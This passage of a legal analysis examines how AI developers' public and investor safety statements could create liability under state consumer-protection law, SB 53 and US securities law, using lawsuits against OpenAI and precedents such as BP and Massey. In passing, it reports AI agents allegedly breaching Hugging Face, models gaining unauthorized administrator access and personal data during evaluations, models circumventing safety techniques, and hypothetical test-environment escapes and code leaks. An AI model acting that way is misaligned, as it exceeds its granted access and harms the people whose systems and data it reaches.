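Florida had sued OpenAI on June 1, before the break-in, over ChatGPT's safety for its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." The state sued under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and added a nuisance claim. The complaint has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

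Some of the statements Florida challenges would be easier for a court to find false than others. OpenAI says on its website that safety is "core to our mission", which is probably too vague to be proved false. The same is likely true of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that ChatGPT-5 was like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". An advertisement telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT is much more specific. If the protections could be turned off, or did not work for some teenagers, the state could prove it.

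Florida also objects that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It cites an international study by broadcasters, in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. That figure covers several companies' chatbots, so it doesn't establish ChatGPT's error rate. OpenAI can also point out that ChatGPT displays a warning that it makes mistakes. But under the deception test, a warning that customers see only after signing up may not correct the impression an advertisement gave them.

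Unlike California, Florida sued Altman personally, alleging that he directed the company's safety policies and chose which ChatGPT features to release. The state says it brings no federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per willful violation, and a violation can be willful even if the company didn't know its conduct was deceptive, as long as it should have known.

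Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Boone reports that the states also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

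Materiality should be much easier to prove in these nine cases than in California's, because a parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers is likely to rely on that claim when deciding whether to let their child use it. As far as is known, no court has yet ruled on whether any of the statements was deceptive.

### The Hawaii lawsuit over the 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to control AI systems much smarter than humans. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

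Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court in 2025 and described the case in the Scientific American article *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He asked for a temporary order to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures it had endorsed, including restoring the 20 percent commitment.

Hunt claimed that OpenAI's products were defective, that the company had failed to warn about their risks, that it had designed them negligently, and that they were a public nuisance. He used the pledge as evidence of what OpenAI itself considered necessary, and did not claim that it was a contract or that breaking it was deceptive. This avoids the problem that OpenAI owed him nothing under the pledge. But a judge who found ChatGPT defective would normally order the defect fixed, and it is hard to see how a share of research computing would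 fix it.

OpenAI responded that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Hunt published his account before the court had ruled on that argument, and no court has since ordered OpenAI to restore the pledge. He would also have had to show a concrete injury of his own, as federal courts require of everyone who sues. A state suing for deception would not have to show such an injury, but it would have to explain how a promise about research computing affected consumers. The pledge's wording would also limit any remedy, because 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 is a tiny share of what it has now.

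### Other private lawsuits

A claim of "negligent undertaking" could also give a safety promise legal force. Michael Lines alleges this in his California lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, along with product liability and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). A person who takes on the task of protecting others, even for free, must do it with reasonable care. Someone physically hurt as a result of carelessness can sue if it increased the danger or if people relied on the protection. For example, parents might stop checking their children's messages because a developer announced that it would alert them when a teenager discusses suicide. If the alerts fail because of the developer's carelessness, the parents may have a claim even without a contract for that service.

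On November 12, four organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings about AI, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs agree with these warnings and use them to argue that the companies knowingly continue with something dangerous. A developer that speaks frankly about risk may therefore give plaintiffs evidence against it. Playing down the danger is legally risky too, since a false reassurance could violate SB 53 as well as consumer-protection law.

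Marc Kasky could sue Nike without having lost money or property, but California voters began requiring such a loss in 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization meets this requirement if it diverted staff time or other resources to counter the practice it is challenging. The four groups will presumably have to show that they diverted resources for that purpose and not merely to prepare a lawsuit.

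Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing someone else's system without permission. LASST also relies on a new state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Its case does not depend on any statement by the company. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

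That new law may not settle whether the access was knowing. Even if OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did, LASST still has to show that it was, and OpenAI can say that none of its staff knew about the attack while it was happening. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again.

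### The safety committee example under the deception test

In the earlier example, a blog post promises that a safety committee will review a model before any internal use. If the committee missed one review, of the company's most capable model, because of an error in its log, SB 53's good-faith exception might excuse the statement. An honest mistake is no defense under section 5 or California's Unfair Competition Law, so a case under either would depend on whether the statement was material to consumers.

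Most individual subscribers probably would not care about the missed review. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but the developer could try to rebut that presumption with evidence of what its customers consider when they choose a product. A bank that lets the developer store its records might well care, because an unreviewed model with access to the developer's systems could reach those records. If the developer's sales staff had sent the sentence to banks that asked about security, the developer would find it very hard to argue that the sentence was immaterial.

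Even an old, dated post could create legal risk if the developer links to it from its sign-up page, because the developer is then arguably still making the claim to each new customer. The developer should remove the link once it stops the reviews.

If the FTC won, the developer would probably have to accept an order but pay nothing for a first offense, while California could seek money immediately. If the sales staff had sent the sentence to 3,000 California businesses and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $7.5 million. If the sentence had appeared only on the blog, the state and the developer would first have to argue over whether one post counts as one violation or thousands.

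## Securities law: what a developer tells investors

Developers also describe their safety practices to people who buy their shares, and US law gives those buyers stronger rights than it gives customers or the public. Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic did so for a sale worth about $81 billion in November 2026. If that document contained a material falsehood, buyers who lost money could sue for their losses without needing an attorney general to act for them or having to prove that anyone at Anthropic knew of the falsehood.

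### Rule 10b-5 and Section 11

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, prohibits material falsehoods and half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. It can apply to an interview or a blog post as well as to an official filing. It also covers companies that are not listed on an exchange, for example when they sell shares to a venture fund. To win damages under the rule, an investor must prove that:

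1. the company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact
2. it acted with scienter (intent or, in most courts, recklessness)
3. the investor relied on the statement when buying or selling
4. the falsehood caused a financial loss

An investor can show that she relied on a company's statements without having read them. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court reasoned that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has said in public. Courts therefore presume that someone who buys at the market price relied on those statements.

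Scienter is much harder to establish. Since 1995, investors' complaints have had to include facts that strongly suggest it, and investors generally cannot demand the company's documents until a judge allows the case to proceed. An investor who suspects that a developer lied about its safety tests may therefore need a leak or a whistleblower to get those facts.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only registration statements, but it removes most of these obstacles. The company that issued the shares is liable for a material falsehood even if it made an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

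| | Rule 10b-5 (investor lawsuits) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements | Any public or private statement connected with trading in the shares | Only the registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | None for the company |
| Reliance | Required, but often presumed | Usually not required |
| Loss | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused it | The law presumes it, and the company can try to prove other causes |
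| Who can sue | People who bought or sold while the falsehood affected the price | People who bought shares covered by the registration statement |

Section 11 is therefore stricter than SB 53's ban on false statements, which excuses honest and reasonable mistakes. It can also cost a company far more. If a falsehood cost buyers one dollar on each of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering, their losses would total $980 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

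The Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that investors suing under Section 11 must show that their shares came from the offering the registration statement covered. This becomes harder once employees and early backers start selling other shares on the same exchange, because later buyers often cannot tell which kind they bought.

The SEC can also sue. It does not have to prove reliance or loss, and under parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, it only has to show that the company was negligent.

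### What a reasonable investor would consider important

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC v. Northway* (1976), a case about what two companies had told shareholders before a vote. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. In *Basic*, the Court applied this test to Rule 10b-5 and explained that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

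Suppose a developer conceals a 2% chance that regulators will make it withdraw its main model, and the withdrawal would reduce the company's value by $200 billion. The expected loss is $4 billion, so the risk could well be material even though withdrawal is unlikely.

Safety failures can matter to investors for ordinary business reasons. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to business customers' trust. He tells investors to look for material safety incidents in Anthropic's filing, and expects the company to say more about them than almost any competitor because safety is central to its brand. A company that markets itself on safety would struggle to argue that its investors don't care about it.

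A larger company could make that argument more easily. A false statement about one of Google DeepMind's safety tests might barely affect the value of its parent, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. The same statement could be material at a company that sells little besides AI models, although the danger to the public would be the same.

### Opinions, omissions and promises

Many safety statements begin with "we believe". The Supreme Court considered statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case against a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. If a developer writes "we believe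 our safeguards are adequate", investors may assume that somebody tested them. The statement could be misleading if nobody did, or if the company's own testers had found them inadequate.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a "pure omission", or saying nothing about a subject, does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers false and misleading statements, even if SEC rules required the company to disclose the information. An investor must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The company in that case, Macquarie Infrastructure, owned storage terminals for heavy fuel oil and had not discussed a coming United Nations rule that would reduce demand for the oil.

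A listed developer that never mentions a model's escape from its test environment may therefore avoid liability under that part of the rule. But if it tells investors that it tests models in isolated environments, leaving out the escape could make that statement a half-truth. Section 11 is broader because it expressly covers facts that a company had to include in its registration statement but left out. Those facts include the main risks of the investment, so leaving out a material escape could be enough for liability.

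Promises and predictions have special protection in investor lawsuits. Since 1995, a listed company has generally not been liable for a forward-looking statement if it identifies it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Congress excluded from this protection statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and statements by companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC, which include most private developers.

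This exclusion has a limited effect. Suppose a developer writes in its IPO filing that it will stop training any model it cannot control, and two years later it keeps training one. The developer can't use the statutory protection, but its promise still wasn't false if the company meant it at the time. Under an older judge-made doctrine, specific warnings can also make a prediction immaterial. The investor's best case would be that when the filing took effect, the company had already decided not to stop or had no means of doing so.

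### The Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI offerings

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1 and made the document public on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, and Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

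The offering passed SpaceX's as the largest ever. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Section 11 therefore also covers anything SpaceX wrote about xAI's safety in its registration statement. But a court deciding whether such a statement was material would weigh it against the value of the whole company, which also launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

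OpenAI has also submitted a confidential draft registration statement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which put the company's valuation at $852 billion. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reports that OpenAI announced the draft in June because it expected a leak, and that it had not decided when to go public. A draft creates no liability under Section 11, which applies only once a registration statement takes effect, but Rule 10b-5 already covers what OpenAI tells the investors who buy its shares privately.

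### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts this at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

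A company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2019, Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle a charge that it had described the misuse of its users' data this way. Anthropic avoided the problem in at least one passage of its SEC filing, where it wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

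According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

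If investigators had found such evidence before November 18, that last claim was false when the filing took effect. Anthropic would then be liable under Section 11 if the claim was material. If investigators had hardly looked, the claim would be literally true, but investors could argue that it implied a proper search.

Anthropic was more guarded about its commitments. It acknowledged that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company will embed outside evaluators but will adopt its other proposals for "Pacing the Frontier" only if the rest of the industry does. He thinks the filing understates both the danger and how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety.

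These passages make it harder for investors to sue. Someone who bought shares after Anthropic said it would not act alone can hardly complain that it did not. A court would also read a bolder promise on Anthropic's website alongside the filing, since both are part of the total mix of information. But the warnings protect Anthropic only against its own investors. According to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Anthropic told them that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

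### The safety committee example in an investor lawsuit

Suppose a developer goes public at $50 a share, and its registration statement contains the sentence from the earlier example, "No model is used internally until our safety committee has reviewed its risk assessment." But the committee had missed the company's most capable model because of an error in its log. A year later, the company admits that engineers gave this model access to the company's code without a review, and that the model leaked some of it. The share price falls to $40.

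Under Section 11, the company could not defend itself by showing that the error in the log was honest. The company would probably argue that one missed review out of 40 was immaterial. Investors could reply that the model had access to the company's main asset and that the leak showed why the review mattered. If they won, damages would start at $10 a share, but the company would owe only $3 a share if it proved that the other $7 of the fall came from a slump in all technology shares. Directors who had asked how the committee worked and checked its records might escape liability.

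If the sentence had appeared only in a blog post, Section 11 would not apply. A claim under Rule 10b-5 would probably fail because an honest error is not scienter. The case would be much stronger if the committee's chair had complained about the missed review and then approved the post. But investors would have to learn of the complaint before they could demand the company's emails.

Investors would also need to show a loss. If the missed review became public without any leak and the share price did not move, they would recover nothing, even if the chair had lied. A state bringing a consumer-protection case would not need to show that investors lost money.

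If the company followed its rule until the registration statement took effect and dropped it a month later, the sentence was accurate on the date that counts under Section 11. Under Rule 10b-5, as under SB 53, the company would have no general duty to correct the old sentence but could be liable for repeating it.

### The SEC's cases about AI claims

The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI, but the best-known ones concern what a product could do rather than whether it was safe. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that needed human help with most orders. The SEC imposed no penalty, citing Presto's cooperation and financial condition.

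That April, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, and prosecutors charged him with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers did so by hand. In cases like these, an investigator can test the claim by counting how often a human stepped in, but it is much harder to disprove a claim that a model is unlikely to escape its developer's control.

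### What companies disclosed before AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well securities filings cover the harm that AI systems cause. The study drew on 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's.

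The researchers had company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. For each incident, they checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it then disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
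| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and false output, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies that disclose many kinds of risk will match some incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents to measure this effect. Chance alone would have matched 29% of the harms to society to an earlier disclosure, compared with 1% in the real data.

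Disclosure has improved, though unevenly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social harms it has stayed at 96% since 2024. Companies also rarely admitted that a risk had become real, reporting fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The study has limits that matter for frontier developers. It covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it leaves out OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Five large companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The databases depend on news coverage, so they miss incidents that stayed secret. AI models did most of the labeling and may have misread some passages.

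Matching by type also favors companies, because a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as disclosure for any chatbot error. But the 50% figure partly reflects how finely the researchers divided the risks. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% if a warning about any harm from AI is enough. None of these figures measures illegal conduct, since a company may lawfully leave out a risk that is immaterial to its investors.

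### Harm that shareholders do not bear

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings mainly when someone can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company violates can sue or complain to a regulator, but disinformation harms everyone a little, so it rarely gives any one person a claim. The researchers could not observe what the incidents cost, so they cannot rule out that companies concealed some real financial risks.

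Securities law also has a gap for catastrophic risk, because shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested. For the owners of a company worth $1 trillion, an accident that causes $5 trillion in damage may be no worse than one that causes $1 trillion, because either could bankrupt the company. The remaining $4 trillion would fall on other people and would hardly affect what a reasonable investor wants to know.

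A false statement about safety can even benefit shareholders, because a developer that secretly cuts its testing budget makes more profit if nothing goes wrong. People later injured by a model cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11 unless they also traded the developer's shares, and then they can recover only what they lost on those shares.

Chakravorti similarly criticizes Anthropic's filing for presenting harms to the public as possible costs to the company. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so these requirements give the public no more power than securities law does.

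### Why more warnings may tell investors less

Requiring companies to disclose more could make their filings less useful. Early research on cybersecurity linked the risks companies described to the breaches they later suffered. In 2011, the SEC issued guidance on disclosing such risks. The link then weakened as companies began to include cybersecurity warnings regardless of their actual exposure, according to a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

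AI warnings may also be becoming routine. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, although the SEC has declined to adopt rules specific to AI. Companies have good reason to add warnings, because the warnings rarely harm them much and may help them in court. An investor comparing two developers would learn more from how often each one's models had escaped a test environment than from further warnings about what AI might do.

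## How earlier corporate statements about safety fared in court

No court has decided whether a frontier developer misled anyone about safety. But courts and the SEC have dealt with similar statements by a software company, an oil company, a coal company and an aircraft maker, mostly under Rule 10b-5 and other securities laws. Most of the court rulings came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Lawyers call a statement actionable if it passes that test, but the plaintiff still has to prove it was false.

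### SolarWinds and its Security Statement

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in the company's updates, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

The SEC's best evidence was a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had kept on its website since 2017. In it, the company told customers that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access their jobs required. According to the SEC, SolarWinds routinely gave employees administrator rights they did not need, and one of its passwords was "solarwinds123". Brown had warned in internal presentations that access to critical systems was inappropriate.

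In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the SEC pursue its fraud claim over SolarWinds's Security Statement. He found that the SEC had plausibly alleged misrepresentations about access controls, many "amounting to flat falsehoods". SolarWinds objected that it had written the public web page for customers, but the judge reasoned that investors could read it too.

The judge dismissed most of the SEC's other claims against SolarWinds. He ruled that the press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company praised its own commitment to security were puffery, and that its warnings to investors about hacking were adequate. He declined to judge its first report of the attack with hindsight, and he rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls.

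The case never reached trial. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but the SEC dropped the case in November. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the joint filing did not address what might have changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The SEC can't bring these claims again, but other judges can still follow the 2024 ruling if they find it persuasive.

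Anthropic makes the same sort of claim in its Transparency Hub, where it describes two-party controls and multifactor authentication, as the one in the Security Statement. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a false statement in the hub could support an investor's lawsuit even if Anthropic wrote it to reassure customers.

### BP and the Baker Panel

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired, killed eleven workers and started an oil spill that BP took 87 days to stop. By the end of May, BP's shares had lost 48% of their value. Investors sued over 46 statements, and Judge Keith Ellison of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas assessed them in a February 2012 ruling, *In re BP*.

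BP had a history of accidents. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, it set up a panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. In January 2007, the panel made ten recommendations on process safety, which means preventing explosions, leaks and other major accidents in industrial operations. Over the next three years, BP's executives repeatedly told investors that process safety was improving.

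Ellison dismissed the claims over general statements such as "Safety remains our number one priority and we can see clear progress." Quoting an earlier case, he called such talk of progress "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable" to matter to an investor. Even the investors' detailed evidence of poor safety could not show whether BP had made "progress", because there was no standard for measuring it.

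He came to the opposite conclusion about statements in which BP measured its progress against the panel's report. For example, he found it actionable that BP said it was "making good progress in addressing the recommendations of the Baker Panel". The recommendations were not very precise, and the first asked BP's leaders to provide "effective leadership" on process safety and to match their message with their policies and actions. But BP had chosen to measure itself by them, and the explosion was similar enough to its earlier accidents to raise doubts about whether it had carried them out.

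A safety framework could serve the same purpose in a case against an AI developer. A court can check "we followed our framework for this release" against a written document, but it has no such standard for "we take safety seriously". Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks vague, and a developer would argue this in its defense. The BP ruling suggests that a fairly loose document can still be enough if the company keeps citing it as proof of its progress. Ellison also wrote that a promise repeated often enough can become a statement of "current and ongoing compliance", which could matter to a developer that restates its commitments with every model.

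### What BP said it could do

Before the explosion, BP stated in its response plan for the Gulf of Mexico that it and its contractors "could recover approximately 491,721 barrels of oil per day". The investors alleged that BP could not contain the spill even though far less oil escaped than in its worst-case estimates. According to Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas Offers Guidance as to the Types of Representations*, Ellison found BP's recovery figure actionable. Ellison reached the same conclusion about BP's claim that it did not tolerate retaliation against workers who raised safety concerns, because the investors alleged that BP had fired such workers.

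The investors did worse when they argued that BP's accidents showed its statements about managing risk were false. Ellison replied that this argument "mistakenly equates risk with falsity". A company in a dangerous business can manage risk and still have accidents, so the investors needed to identify specific flaws in BP's system for managing risk. By the same reasoning, a model's escape would not by itself prove that a developer had lied about managing the risk of escapes. Messages showing that the developer's engineers already knew the test environment was insecure would be much better evidence.

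On the same day, Ellison dismissed all of a second complaint, about BP's drilling in the Gulf, as the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas recounted in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2013). Investors amended their complaints, some with more success. BP had said that its new safety management system governed "every BP project, site, operation and facility", a statement Ellison had at first found too general. The investors now alleged that, contrary to this statement, the system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon, and he allowed claims about the system's scope to proceed.

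Even so, investors who had bought shares before the explosion could not sue as a group. In 2015, a federal appeals court agreed with Ellison that their method of calculating damages did not work for all of them, since some might have bought the shares even if they had known the real risk. Few investors can afford to sue a company like BP alone. A developer's shareholders could face the same problem if they claimed it had understated the risk of a disaster that later happened.

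BP paid more for what it said after the Deepwater Horizon explosion than for what it said before. It told the public that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking when its internal estimates were far higher. The SEC obtained $525 million from BP over the understatement in 2012, and investors who had bought shares during the spill settled for $175 million in 2016. These claims were easier to prove because BP's own estimates contradicted its public figure.

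### Massey Energy's injury rates

Two weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy. Massey had told investors for years that its mines were safe. It relied mainly on the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked that kept a miner from normal work for at least a day. It reported that this rate had fallen from 2.05 in 2007 to 1.67 in 2009.

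In September 2010, Massey admitted that the figures were wrong. The true rate for 2009 was 2.33, 40% higher than the company had reported. Massey blamed lapses in its reporting procedures, but miners testified to Congress that the company discouraged injured workers from filing the paperwork and paid them to sit in the bathhouse or stay at home.

The investors' lawsuit covered statements from February 2008 to July 2010, so it dealt mostly with what Massey said before the explosion. In March 2012, the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused to dismiss any of it, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*. The court found that Massey's correction was enough to support the allegation that the injury rates had been false. It also found the rates plausibly material, because Massey had promoted them to investors at every opportunity.

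The court also treated the rates as a possible half-truth, because Massey had published the one measure that made it look good without giving a balanced view of its safety record. Federal inspectors had issued more than 500 citations at Upper Big Branch in 2009, more than double the 2008 total. Massey said in its annual reports that violations "occur from time to time", which the court found hard to reconcile with those numbers. A developer that publishes only its model's best safety score could face a similar argument, particularly if its other tests went badly.

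Massey replied that anyone could have looked up its citations on the website of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines. This argument, known as the truth-on-the-market defense, can succeed if the true facts reached investors with enough intensity and credibility to correct the false impression. The court would not decide that question without evidence about how usable the website was. It added that investors could not have learned from any website about Massey's alleged practice of warning miners when inspectors arrived. The case settled for $265 million.

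### The Blankenship trial

Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, also faced criminal charges. According to the *Donald Blankenship Indictment* (2014), he conspired to break mine safety rules, then made false statements to the SEC and investors after the explosion. Prosecutors challenged in particular Massey's statements that it did not "condone" breaches of MSHA's rules and that "We strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times," according to WV MetroNews (2015).

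In December 2015, a jury convicted a former coal CEO of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, but acquitted him of making false statements and of securities fraud (Mattise and Raby, *Ex-coal CEO convicted of misdemeanor conspiracy*, 2015). He served a year in prison.

The verdict looks inconsistent, since a chief executive who conspires to break safety rules surely condones some violations. Jurors do not have to explain themselves, but the wording of the statements may have helped him. A company can "strive" to comply and often fail, and "condone" describes an attitude. Prosecutors also had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew the statements were false, whereas an investor in a civil case only has to show that her claims are probably true.

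In the same statement to investors, reproduced by the US Department of Justice, Massey wrote that its injury rate had been better than the industry average "for 17 of the past 19 years". That claim can be checked year by year, but it would have been harder to prosecute in one respect, because Massey blamed the errors in its rates on poor reporting, and Blankenship could have said that he believed the figures.

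### Boeing's assurances about the 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. The plane's flight control software, known as MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A month later, Boeing issued a press release that drew attention to possible errors by the pilots and the airline's maintenance staff, and assured the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". But according to the SEC (2022), an internal review had already concluded that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had begun to redesign it.

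A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, then told analysts and reporters that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through the certification process, although he knew of information that called parts of the process into question. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

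The SEC found only that Boeing was negligent. The agency's order, quoted in NYU Law's *The Boeing Company*, describes a "failure to exercise reasonable care" in public statements. This suggests that an AI developer's statement after an incident might be treated as negligent even if nobody at the company meant to deceive. However, Boeing settled, so no judge tested the SEC's reasoning.

Boeing's comparison of its plane with every plane ever flown was much more misleading than its wording suggests, because it omitted a dangerous fault that Boeing's own engineers had found. Boeing could have argued in court that the comparison was puffery, and in an advertisement it might have been. But Boeing made it a month after a fatal crash, when readers wanted to know whether the plane had such a fault.

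### Where the line falls

Courts in these cases were more willing to allow claims about a company's specific descriptions of what it was doing than claims about its statements of values and ambitions. Two of the examples below do not fit this pattern.

| Statement | Result on a motion to dismiss | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds: employees get only the access they need | Allowed | Records of who had administrator rights |
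| BP: good progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations | Allowed | The ten recommendations |
| BP: safety is "our number one priority" | Dismissed | None the judge considered measurable |
| Massey: 1.67 injuries per 200,000 hours | Allowed | Massey's corrected figure |
| Massey: safety is "job one every day" | Allowed | Citations and deaths, according to the investors |
| BP: "We document and rigorously follow procedures" | Dismissed | BP's procedures and records |

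Investors usually lose when they sue over a company's code of conduct. Investors in Hewlett-Packard sued because the company had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the claim and called such codes "inherently aspirational". A developer might argue that its safety framework is aspirational too. That argument would be weak if SB 53 required the developer to follow the framework, and weaker still if the developer had publicly said it was doing so.

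A 2022 ruling on Peabody, another coal company, follows the same pattern. Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* reports that the judge allowed claims over statements about a particular mine fire and dismissed those over the other statements.

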